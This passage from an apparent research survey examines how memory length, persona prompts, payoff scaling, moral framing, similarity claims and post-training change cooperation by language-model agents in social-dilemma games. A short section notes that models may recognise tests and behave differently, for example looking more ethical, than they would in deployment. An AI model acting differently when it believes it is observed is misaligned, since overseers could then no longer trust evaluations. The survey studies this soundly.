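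| Encounters remembered per neighbour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with assigned personalities | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Cooperation with no assigned personality | 96% | 83% | 75% | 51% |

Hishiki and colleagues always showed agents their neighbours' current strategies, so an agent with no memory still knew who was defecting. Their zero-memory condition is therefore closer to one visible round in *The Memory Curse*, which usually helped cooperation. The two results conflict less than they first seem to, because in both studies cooperation declines once agents see more than a minimum.

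The decline started much sooner in the crowd, perhaps because there was more defection to remember. Half the agents began by defecting, and the program reversed each agent's choice 3% of the time, or about three accidental changes per step. The safe number of remembered encounters probably depends on how often partners defect by accident, among other things, so an operator can't take that number from either study.

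### Five hundred choices are not one long task

A 500-round game is long enough for habits to form, but every round offers the same choice with the same payoffs, and only the record of past rounds carries over. Two agents that have defected a hundred times can still earn the full cooperative payoff in the next round if both cooperate. In GovSim, by contrast, a collapsed stock never recovers.

A long task is more like running a building project. An agent might reserve a crane in March that another contractor needs in May, and learn only in July that the contractor will no longer work with it. The agent has to plan for delayed effects, make some choices it can't undo, and keep track of its goal. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, agents often choose steps that make sense locally but lead away from the overall goal. That failure had little chance to occur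 in *The Memory Curse*, because the prompt restated the rules and the goal every round.

Irreversible steps also change what counts as a good cooperation rate. An agent that cooperates in 99% of decisions does very well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if a single defection, such as leaking a partner's prices, ends the relationship, the same agent has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 independent decisions without defecting. The 95% threshold for immunity allows 25 defections in 500 rounds.

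A real partner may also accept an explanation, but players in these games could not give one. *From Apology to Action* (2026) let agents apologise between rounds of a similar game. When Claude apologised after its own defection, it was generally more likely to cooperate in the next round. Mistral's apologies were a much weaker sign that it would cooperate. In one set of 30 trials that began after one side had exploited the other, both agents apologised and then both defected.

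Researchers have begun to add lasting consequences to short games, but doing so can easily remove the social dilemma. In a pilot for *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), groups of four agents drew on a shared reserve for eight periods, and some conditions made the payoffs persist. But the program granted every request in full, so no agent's choice could affect another's outcome. According to the paper, the pilot therefore tests neither cooperation nor free-riding. A simulated business year with competing agents comes closer to a long task than either design.

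### When the agent keeps notes instead of a transcript

Liu and colleagues gave their agents an exact list of past moves, but many deployed agents have a different kind of memory. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes memory systems that move information between short-term and long-term stores, learn when to look something up, or link notes to one another. What an agent with such a system sees of a past defection depends on what it wrote down and what it retrieves.

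Some social simulations already work this way. In the commons game in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), each agent retrieves ten short entries, which can include an agreed catch limit or a shared commitment to conserve fish. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents play Avalon, a hidden-role game, and carry their written observations about other players from one game to the next.

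No 2026 experiment, however, seems to have replaced the full record with a summary in a social dilemma and measured how cooperation changed. The closest is *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference between any two formats was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2. It was 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this was not statistically significant, and neither were the smaller differences for the other two models. The statistics were added to the full record, and ten rounds hardly need summarising, so these results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave after condensing a year of dealings into a page.

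A summary could raise or lower cooperation. "Delivered on time in 38 of 40 weeks" would show that the two failures were rare, and might work like the invented cooperative rounds. "Unreliable, do not extend credit" could reduce cooperation more than the transcript would, because a defection eventually drops out of an 80-round window while a verdict in the notes may stay permanently. If the agent writes the summary itself just after a defection, the notes may preserve a harsher judgement than it would make later.

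Memory also serves different purposes in different tasks. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that compete for jobs to survive. When their memories were removed, the agents collided over the same jobs about as often as before but attempted far more of the hard ones. They had apparently used memory to judge risk and discussion to avoid collisions. An operator who shortened such an agent's history to make it more forgiving might make it reckless instead.

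Shortening the history has a drawback even in the simple games. An agent that sees only two rounds can't recognise a partner that defects once, cooperates for two rounds and then defects again. Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other, so none of their agents faced an opponent that was trying to exploit a short memory.

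## Changing the prompt: personas, instructions and stated stakes

Besides choosing the length of an agent's memory, operators write the part of the prompt that tells the agent its role, its goal and what is at stake. If a few sentences there can make a cooperative agent selfish, a cooperation rate measured under one prompt depends on both the model and the prompt, and a firm that writes a different prompt may get an agent that behaves differently. Researchers can separate the prompt's influence from the model's by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt.

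### Telling a model how much to care

Psychologists measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs, by asking for six choices between ways of dividing points with a stranger. They convert the averages into an angle:

angle = arctan [(average points for the other − 50) / (average points for oneself − 50)]

Someone who always takes as many points as possible, and gives the other person more only when that doesn't reduce their own points, scores about 8 degrees, while someone who always picks the most equal division scores about 37. Scores between roughly 22 and 57 count as prosocial.

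*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* gave eight models 56 such profiles from people who had played its take-or-pass game. Each prompt contained one person's six choices, the angle and its label, and an instruction that the model "must act accordingly" in other tasks. In the game, a player who takes on the first turn gets 30 points and leaves 10 for the other. A player who takes on the sixth and last turn gets 180 and leaves 60. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn takes on the first turn in both versions.

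The models largely did so. On every turn but one, a higher angle made them less likely to take. The exception was the last turn of the version where passing leaves both players with nothing. When the researchers combined the profiles in the proportions found among people, the gap between the models' and people's rates of taking shrank by an average of 25% in that version and 36% in the version with equal shares.

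A persona can push cooperation in a chosen direction, but the resulting level often still differed from people's. In the version of the game that can end with nothing, tossing a coin each turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models did, even with the profiles. In the other version, GPT-5.4-Mini matched people most closely, yet its chance of passing a comprehension test on the game was below 23%, so a model can evidently resemble people on average without having understood the rules.

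The researchers also gave the models the six-choice test with no persona. Reversing the order of the options changed the answers, and so did asking the model to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. GPT-5.4's answers went from selfish to prosocial when it was asked for a prediction. On average, a model's score had no detectable connection with how it played the game, although people's scores are connected with how they play. A buyer therefore can't rely on this questionnaire to predict how a model will behave.

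Without a persona, each model's play was much steadier. It hardly changed between the two versions of the game or the two styles of prompt, though it differed widely from model to model. The models seem to have default ways of playing this game that do not show up in the questionnaire and that an explicit persona can override.

### Types that survived rewording

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* seems to suggest the opposite, since its egoists and altruists continued to behave as such across prompts. The study simulated a town of 225 agents and nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent is happiest in a block that is half full. Up to that point, its satisfaction is twice the block's density. Beyond it, satisfaction is 1.5 minus the density, so a block slightly over half full is better than one under half full by the same amount.

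Suppose an agent leaves a block of 20 for a block of 30, and its own satisfaction rises by 0.08, from 0.80 to 0.88. Each of the 19 agents it leaves behind loses 0.04 and each of the 30 it joins loses 0.02, so the other agents lose 1.36 in total. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini tended to make moves that benefited themselves, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models tended to protect the group's total satisfaction.

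The researchers used three levels of prompt. The simplest didn't mention other agents, the next mentioned that others with similar preferences were also deciding, and the last included an instruction to consider how the agent's move might influence them. At every level, agents had to weigh both their own satisfaction and the town's, never only one of them. The egoists also became considerably more altruistic when the researchers added a public message board.

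The two studies are compatible if models differ in how they act when their instructions leave a choice open. An instruction to consider both sides leaves the trade-off to the model, so its own tendencies show, whereas a persona with a stated orientation largely determines the trade-off. Commercial prompts will probably fall somewhere between the two.

### Multiplying every payoff

Another way to test the prompt's influence is to change the size of the payoffs it states. An expected-payoff maximiser picks the option whose possible payoffs, weighted by probability, have the highest sum. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes every sum ten times larger, so the choice stays the same. The same holds for repeated play. With payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is at least as good as defecting if the continuation probability is at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. Multiplying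 all the payoffs by ten doesn't change this threshold.

A player with moral concerns can respond differently. Levitt and List argue that as the stakes rise, money counts for more relative to those concerns. Suppose a player dislikes exploiting a cooperator as much as losing 3 points, whatever the scale of the payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator gains 0.4 points if the payoffs above are divided by ten, 4 points if they are unchanged and 40 if they are multiplied by ten. This player would cooperate at the smallest scale and defect at the other two. A change in behaviour when payoffs are rescaled is therefore evidence that the player isn't simply maximising them.

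*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports this test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Pairs of agents played ten rounds in English or Vietnamese, with every payoff multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as payoffs shrank, and Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew. Claude's response was weak and inconsistent. An operator couldn't use these results to predict even the direction of the effect for a fourth model.

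The experiment has problems that make each of these results doubtful. The methods section calls the numbers payoffs, but the results treat them as penalties. Huynh and colleagues label option A as defection, which is correct for the basic table of outcomes only if the numbers are penalties. The table printed for the smallest scale also has two entries swapped, which makes one option better for both players and removes the dilemma. This could be just a misprint, but if the agents saw that table, they played a different game at the smallest scale. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude sometimes played to maximise penalties at that scale when the game was in Vietnamese.

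Each agent also had an assigned personality, either cooperative or selfish. The same researchers tested these personalities in a three-player public goods game. With a selfish personality, GPT-4o never contributed, and Claude and Mistral contributed about 2% and 1% of the time. With a cooperative personality, the models contributed more often, but one model's rate differed by as much as 29 percentage points between English and Vietnamese prompts.

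Even a flawless version of the scaling test would not show how a model behaves when more is at stake. A person who plays for £100 instead of £1 can go home with £100, but a model receives nothing in either case. Scoring 60 points instead of 0.6 changes only the text it reads in the next prompt. If the model responds to the larger number, the test shows how it handles text about large sums, which may still be useful to know because a deployed agent will read such text too. If it doesn't respond, that doesn't show that the agent would be equally careful with a small order and a large one.

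A deployed model doesn't bear its operator's financial losses either. Unlike in an experiment, though, its choices have consequences for other people, and it can find signs of those consequences in emails, invoices and complaints that no experimenter wrote. Rewards used in training are different because they change the model itself.

### When the profitable choice breaks a contract

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave the agents a moral reason to cooperate, rather than larger numbers. Their testbed, MoralSim, puts a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game into three business stories. Partners in a joint venture can misreport earnings they have contracted to share. Rival AI companies can train on data that violates users' privacy. Makers of a household cleaner can save money by polluting. In each story, the profitable act is morally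 wrong. A neutral version of each game serves as the baseline.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the privacy story, the two companies compete for 100 potential new users in a month. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, a watchdog notices and only 60 users sign up, 30 for each company. A company therefore gets more users by violating privacy, whatever its rival does, but both get more if neither violates it than if both do.

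The prompts gave the agents no goal. Each agent remembered three rounds and played against a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half the conditions, the simulation ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold. The table gives the average cooperation rate, which in the public goods game is the share of the endowment that the agent contributed.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
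|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when defection was wrong, by 8 to 48 percentage points, and some of their cooperation rates more than tripled with the change of wording. Results from the neutral version would have badly underestimated how much GPT-4o cooperates in a business story. But they predicted the ranking of the models well, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 between the two columns.

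The ranking carried over less well to a different game. Llama-3.3-70B gave more than any other model in the public goods game with sanctions, where its partners were generous copies of itself. In MoralSim, where half its opponents always defected, it came fourth or fifth. An agent that copied its opponent's last move would score about 50% in MoralSim, so a middling score may reflect reciprocity instead of weak morals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its opponent's previous move about 76% of the time, more than any other model. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 76% of the time, which means it often cooperated with opponents that always defected.

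The threat of elimination lowered cooperation in every model, but not all of them put survival first. In rounds where a bad choice could end the game, GPT-4o always stayed above the threshold in the neutral version but only 54% of the time in the moral stories. As with the larger payoffs, "elimination" was only a sentence in the prompt and the end of a program's run. Agents with money or a contract to lose may respond more strongly or more weakly.

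Most models behaved best in the joint venture and worst in the privacy story. This is surprising if their choices depended on harm to others, because misreporting hurts only the partner, while privacy violations and pollution hurt people who have no say. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the players' relationship matters, since they are partners in the joint venture and competitors in the other stories. They did not test a privacy story between partners, which would help separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of the type of harm.

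The researchers also paraphrased two of their set-ups three times each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the cooperation rate changed by only about 2 percentage points on average. Both models therefore responded much more to the prompt's meaning than to its exact wording.

A more serious problem is that the prompt told the model which choice was wrong. In the privacy story, the options were to use "privacy-respecting" or "privacy-violating" data. A deployed agent would be more likely to see a folder of customer records and a deadline, and would have to notice on its own that using the records broke a promise. MoralSim therefore probably overestimates how often these models would do the right thing when deployed, though the overestimate would be smaller if a firm included its privacy rules in the prompt.

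### Recognising the test

Models are trained on many textbooks, lecture notes and research papers that discuss the prisoner's dilemma. When Willis and colleagues asked models to write programs for playing a public goods game, the prompt named the game and labelled the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". Gemini evidently recognized the type of problem, since the description attached to one of its programs calls it a strategy inspired by "Win-Stay, Lose-Shift", a well-known rule from research on repeated games.

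Recognising a test can distort a model's choices in either direction. A model that recognises a one-round prisoner's dilemma may give the textbook answer and defect, so *CoopEval* could make models look more selfish than they would be at work. MoralSim could make them look more moral, because a model that recognises a test of ethics may choose whatever looks most responsible. Newer models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. This doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if they had believed the scenario, so researchers need to vary how recognisable the test is and see whether the choices change.

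Many studies try to hide the game by giving the moves neutral names. Huynh and colleagues used "Option A" and "Option B", the study of social value orientation used X and Y, and the networked prisoner's dilemma used "green" and "brown". This removes the most obvious clues but leaves the payoffs, which a model may recognise just as easily. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference in Borah's study, which could mean that the labels never mattered or that the models recognised the game anyway.

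Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game gives better evidence that familiarity affects choices. One model set the minimum acceptable offer that people usually set in the ordinary game, instead of the one that the new payoffs implied. It seems to have responded to the kind of game it recognised rather than to the payoffs.

MoralSim's stories also make the games harder to recognise, and cooperation rose in all of them. But the stories add moral reasons to cooperate as well, so either change could explain the rise. A researcher could separate the two explanations by using equally elaborate but morally neutral stories, such as one about two firms choosing between delivery schedules, with the same payoffs as the original game.

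None of these comparisons shows what happens when a model stops believing that it is in a test. The two prompt styles in the study of social value orientation come closest to addressing the model's role, but both mentioned a behavioural experiment. Adding "this is real" to the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because a model might find that sentence suspicious. A convincing comparison would give an agent an ordinary task containing an unmentioned social dilemma, then repeat the task with the dilemma pointed out.

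### Being told that the other player is similar

A prompt can also describe the other player, and changing one number in that description can reverse a model's choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

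A selfish agent can have a reason to cooperate. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent believes its partner will match its choice with probability *b* and otherwise defect. If the agent cooperates, it expects 2*b* points. If it defects, its partner also defects, and it gets 1 point. Cooperating is therefore better if *b* is above one half.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's own choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't cause the partner to do anything, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity and tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker. The cooperating models mostly justified their choice by their own payoff and rarely mentioned the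 total for both players, so the similarity score seems to have changed how they calculated their own payoff rather than how much weight they gave their partner's. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but these reasons fit the switch from defection to cooperation as the score rose.

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity score of 80%, but never at the highest scores. In a later experiment, the prompt also named the source of the score, such as a personality test or a set of moral dilemmas. Claude then cooperated more as similarity rose, with high rates of cooperation from 60% upwards. Naming the source was unrelated to the payoffs, but it changed Claude's behaviour at the highest scores from defection to cooperation.

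The source of the similarity score mostly didn't affect the models' choices, even though agreement on a relevant task is better evidence than agreement on an irrelevant one. In one condition, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from random coin tosses or dice rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Three models also cooperated to some extent when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A dishonest partner could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

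The effect also depends on who calculates the similarity score. The researchers compared two methods using the same five models, the same game and the same very difficult exam. When the researchers measured how often the models gave the same answers, the scores were low and the models captured less than 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. When each model rated its similarity to its partner after reading the partner's answers and explanations, the models captured about 62%.

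These results matter for most of the testbeds described so far, which used self-play without telling the agents they were facing copies of themselves. Agents from different firms will often run on the same model. If their operators or the marketplace told them so, some might cooperate where the same models had defected in an experiment. However, Kundu and colleagues found it much harder to obtain cooperation this way with more than two players.

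### Hundreds of agents and the instructions that users copy

In all these experiments, a researcher wrote the prompt. Willis and colleagues asked what happens when users write the prompts and copy one another. They assumed that users give an assistant a broad instruction and don't supervise its individual choices, so they had models turn such instructions into complete strategies.

The researchers gave a model the rules of a game and an instruction to design, for example, an "altruistic" or a "selfish" strategy, which it described in ordinary language. The same model then turned its description into a short program that takes the past rounds as input and returns a move. The researchers used four words for each attitude and produced 512 programs per attitude for each of three models and three games, a total of 9,216. Because the programs run without further calls to the model, hundreds can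 play together with little computation, and a developer can read them before releasing them.

The games lasted 20 rounds. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who, and could not communicate. In the public goods game, each contribution was doubled and then shared among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone received 2 points if at least half the group contributed, while anyone who kept their contribution gained 1 point. In the common-pool game, players chose whether to harvest a renewable resource lightly or heavily.

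Willis and colleagues compared the programs by running each one against every possible sequence of opponents' behaviour in a four-player, seven-round game. The table gives the average cooperation rates.

| Game and instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, prosocial | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Public goods, selfish | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| Collective risk, prosocial | 79% | 70% | 91% |
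| Collective risk, selfish | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| Common pool, prosocial | 51% | 33% | 67% |
| Common pool, selfish | 28% | 12% | 15% |

In this experiment, the instruction usually affected cooperation more than the choice of model did. Changing the instruction moved a model's cooperation within a given game by 21 to 67 percentage points. The most and least cooperative models differed by 5 to 34 points when they played the same game with the same instruction. The instruction could also change how the models ranked. In the public goods game, Gemini was clearly the least cooperative model with a prosocial instruction and slightly the most cooperative with a selfish one.

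In the common-pool game, all three models responded to "collective", one of the four prosocial words, with strategies closer to the selfish set than to those they gave for the other three. A user who asked for a "collective" strategy might therefore get something quite different from a user who asked for an "altruistic" one.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' programs played four games in random groups. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random and decided whether to copy that user's model and attitude. If the other user's payoff was higher by *g*, the probability of copying was

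1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

where payoffs ran from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. A user whose peer had done better by 0.2 copied with a probability of about 55%, compared with 45% if the peer had done worse by 0.2. That is a weak preference for success, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations. Users also switched to a random model or attitude occasionally, so no type disappeared permanently.

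The next table shows the results, averaged over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% when the group earns the lowest possible total and 100% when it earns the highest.

| Game | Prosocial users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Prosocial users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
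| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, users mostly ended up with selfish instructions, and welfare collapsed in all three games. Prosocial users had a better chance in small groups because some of those groups were entirely prosocial. If half of all users are prosocial, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely prosocial, while a group of 64 almost never will be. An entirely prosocial group can do very well, which gives other users a reason to copy its members.

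Larger groups also reduced each contributor's personal return. In the public goods game, a contributor got back half of what it gave in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. The researchers kept the multiplier at 2 throughout, so the results combine the effect of more players with the effect of a smaller personal return. Group size and personal return may change together in real markets, but a marketplace could raise the personal return without making its groups smaller.

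Small-group tests would have misled a developer about how Gemini's programs perform in large groups. In the common-pool game, the programs did well in groups of four whatever the mix of instructions, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half the possible welfare, even when all the instructions were prosocial.

Making a model cooperative by default therefore doesn't guarantee that its deployed agents will cooperate. If users who ask for selfish strategies earn more, others may copy them, and the default will affect fewer and fewer agents. Selection raised cooperation in *CoopEval* when agents had contracts or mediators, but the players in Willis and colleagues' experiment had neither and could not identify defectors. The experiment also left out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any wish to behave decently, and Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.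 Real users may never ask for a "selfish" strategy, but many will ask for the best deal, and the experiment didn't test how models would interpret that request.

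## Cooperation before and after post-training

A model acquires tendencies in stages during training, and these affect how it responds to any prompt. It first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually trains it on demonstrations of good answers, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and afterward rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. One plausible guess is that models learn to cooperate from human writing and lose that tendency in the later stages. If that were right, further training would threaten cooperation almost regardless of what it taught.

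*Coopshift* (October 2026), which shares several authors with *The Memory Curse*, offers the most direct test. It compares three checkpoints (Base, SFT and Aligned) in each of seven lineages of open-weight models, where a lineage is a base model and the models trained from it. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the Aligned checkpoints were trained in different ways. Four lineages used direct preference optimization, which pushes a model towards the preferred answer in a pair, and two used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The seventh, DeepSeekMath, ended with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which has little to do with human preferences.

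Copies of each checkpoint played seven games, with 84 payoff settings in total, for 200 rounds at a time. The long-run goal and the 99% chance of another round were the same as in *The Memory Curse*. The agents saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. The overall averages cover the six games that offer a choice between a cooperative and an uncooperative action. The researchers scored the seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, separately, by the size of the number each player claimed.

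### More history, less cooperation

The table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed when the visible history grew from two rounds to 40.

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu-3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
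| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

All 14 post-trained checkpoints cooperated less with the longer history, which extends the earlier finding about history length to a new set of models. On average, SFT deepened the decline by 6.9 points, and later training deepened it by another 2.8. Both estimates are imprecise because they come from only seven lineages. The 95% interval for the effect of SFT runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points, and the interval for later training includes zero. InternLM2, by contrast, had its largest decline at the Base checkpoint.

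In self-play, changing the checkpoint also changes the model's partners and their earlier moves. The researchers therefore gave SFT and Aligned models identical records saved from earlier public goods games. In prompts where another round was very likely, models that saw the records contributed less than models that didn't, by 16 points at SFT and 22 at Aligned. In prompts where this was the last round, the gaps were 16 and 12 points. Purely selfish calculation can't explain why the records mattered in a last round, but retaliation or imitation could. Hiding the records also made the prompt shorter, which may also have affected contributions.

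### What were the base models doing?

Post-training appeared to reduce cooperation considerably. With 40 rounds visible, Base models cooperated more on average than SFT or Aligned models in all six games. The gap was widest in the donation game, where each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. Base models donated about 54% of the time, SFT models 14% and Aligned models 10%.

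But the base models' donations barely depended on the payoffs. The researchers varied the total benefit of a donation from 1.1 to 2.4 times its cost. For a given cost, the gain from everyone donating was 14 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. The average donation rate was 54.3% at both ends.

A flat line doesn't prove indifference, because a committed altruist might donate at every setting, and even a selfish player could have reason to when there is a 99% chance of another round. The results for individual models are more informative, so the next table gives each base model's cooperation rate with 40 visible rounds, averaged over the payoff settings. In the volunteer game, everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost. In the assurance game, joining a project is worthwhile only if enough others join. The last column gives the average claim in the traveler's dilemma,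 from 0 for the lowest, least cooperative number to 100 for the highest.

| Base model | Public goods | Donation | Volunteer | Assurance | Traveler's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 (Tülu-3) | 98% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 27 |
| Mistral (Zephyr) | 48% | 48% | 51% | 73% | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 42% | 36% | 41% | 37 |
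| OLMo-3 | 10% | 2% | 57% | 96% | 86 |
| Qwen3 (Nemotron-Cascade) | 16% | 1% | 91% | 100% | 58 |

The 54% figure is an average across models that almost always donate, models that almost never do, and two that donate roughly half the time.

SmolLM2 seems to cooperate nearly always in four games and rarely in the fifth, the traveler's dilemma. The action labels may be the reason. *Coopshift* builds on part of the experimental framework of *The Memory Curse*, where "A0" was usually the cooperative move but in the traveler's dilemma meant the lowest number, which is the uncooperative choice. If *Coopshift* kept those labels, a model that picked "A0" nearly every time would produce SmolLM2's results in all five games. DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 could also favor "A0", but less strongly. Rerunning the games with the labels shuffled would be an easy way to test this.

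OLMo-3 and Qwen3 appear to tell the games apart. Both almost always join the assurance project, where joining is the best response when others join. OLMo-3 also volunteered 83% of the time when the cost was one-eighth of the benefit, but only 30% when it was seven-eighths. These are also the two models that hardly ever donate. So the base models with the clearest signs of understanding the games provide no evidence of a cooperative disposition learned from human writing. Larger base models might have one, but the 54% average across these seven is weak evidence that they do.

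Post-training also seems to reduce cooperation less when each model lineage is examined separately. These are the contribution rates in the public goods game, again with 40 visible rounds.

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Tülu-3 | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% |
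| OLMo-3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

The average fell from 58% at Base to 37% at Aligned, entirely because of the three lineages whose base models almost always contributed. In the other four, the Aligned model contributed more than its base model. The decline was more widespread in the donation game, where six of the seven Aligned models donated less than their base models, although OLMo-3's drop was only from 2% to 1%. In the traveler's dilemma, six of the seven SFT models made higher, more cooperative claims than their base models.

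Another possible explanation is that post-training teaches small models to follow the game, rather than making them less cooperative. In the public goods game, as contributing became more costly across the tested range, SFT models' contributions fell by about 10 points, compared with 3 points for Base. A model that gives the same answer whatever it reads won't respond to a partner's defections either, so a stronger response to history may come with the ability to follow the game. InternLM2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because its base model responded to history but very little to the payoffs.

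Some of the payoff results need checking. In the common-pool game, the Aligned version of DeepSeekMath held back about 9% of the time when the temptation to take more was lowest or highest, but about 35% of the time at the two values in between. The researchers seem to have added those middle values when they revised an earlier set of payoffs, so a difference in set-up between batches could explain the jump.

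### A disposition or a response to a word?

In larger, post-trained models, cooperation can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four instruction-tuned models play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the prompt asked only for a move, the three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round of self-play. They still cooperated when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs. The constant cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording, no model settled into constant cooperation in any dilemma.

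The fourth model, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated its probability of cooperating after each of its 32 layers of computation. Defection was more likely for roughly the first three quarters of the layers, then the probability of cooperating rose to 95%, and the last layer reduced it to 39%. By adjusting the model's internal activity along a single direction, they could change its choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. Experiments like these are better evidence about mechanism than a model's stated reasons.

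A perfect cooperation rate that depends on the word "Cooperate" would be of little use to a firm whose agents handle invoices and delivery dates. Even with the word in place, one of the larger models' cooperation collapsed when it played against Llama-3-8B.

### One choice or two hundred rounds

In the public goods game, Aligned models contributed 8.6 points more than SFT models in one isolated choice, but 0.8 points less over 200 rounds with 40 rounds visible. A developer who tested only single choices would have concluded that the last stage of training made the model more cooperative, but that advantage would have disappeared once copies of the model began to interact. The size of the shift varied a great deal across the seven lineages, and two moved in the opposite direction.

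Results are more consistent in the volunteer game. Aligned models volunteered 2.7 percentage points more often than SFT models in single choices and 7.3 percentage points less often in repeated play, and the difference shifted in the same direction in all seven lineages. But less volunteering isn't necessarily worse for the group, because everyone benefits as long as one player volunteers. Suppose each volunteer gives up 62.5 points, and all three players receive 100 if anyone volunteers. The group earns 237.5 points in total with one volunteer and 112.5 with three. If all three players are copies of a base model that always volunteers, they have the highest possible cooperation rate, but two of their three contributions are wasted.

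### A later stage of training raised cooperation again

NVIDIA released more intermediate versions of Nemotron-Cascade than the main comparison used, so the researchers could track that lineage through seven stages. The table shows average cooperation across the six games, with slightly different payoffs.

| Stage | One isolated choice | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58% | 61% | 54% |
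| SFT | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| RLHF | 51% | 59% | 39% |
| RL on following instructions | 66% | 68% | 56% |
| RL on mathematics | 63% | 69% | 58% |
| RL on programming | 60% | 63% | 56% |
| RL on software repair | 60% | 65% | 54% |

The main comparison stops at RLHF, where cooperation with a long history was at its lowest. The next stage rewarded the model for following explicit constraints on its answers, and cooperation rose by 17 points. By the final stage, the model cooperated as often as the base model. A longer history still reduced its cooperation by about 10 points, compared with 6 for the base model, so its response to history had only partly recovered.

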